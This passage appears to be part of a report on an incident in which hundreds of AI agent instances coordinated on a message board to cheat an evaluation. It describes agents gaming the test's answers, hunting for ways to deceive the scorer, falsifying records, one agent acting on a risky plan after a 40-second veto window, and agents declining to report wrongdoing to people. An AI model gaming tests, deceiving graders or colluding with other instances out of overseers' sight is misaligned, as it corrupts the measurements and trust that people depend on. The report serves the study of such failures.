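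The incident may exaggerate how readily instances join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so this group was not typical. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records. METR caught errors in that analysis and expects there were others. The agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the records, although METR found only small tests of this technique.

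The incident is weaker evidence of sustained execution than its scale suggests. The agents never found a general way to pass the impossible tasks during the period METR studied. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly on July 12 for unknown reasons, and might have made further progress had they continued. METR thinks the group achieved some things that even a long-running single agent could not have, but finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents.

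Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers that the test would accept. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent much of their effort looking for ways to deceive it. METR understands that there was no such check. Hundreds of agents exchanged results for days without correcting this shared mistake.

Individual failures also mattered less in this work than in a long chain of dependent steps. Many agents could try different approaches and copy one that succeeded, so hundreds of failed attempts did little harm to the group. Coordination was sometimes poor as well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied.

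OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills, so for its purposes the group would have been unreliable even if it had achieved everything it attempted. Some agents that noticed the wrongdoing saw nobody they could tell, so a way for any instance to contact a person might have helped. An organization could easily provide one. But other agents reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task, so a channel would help only if instances were also willing to use it.
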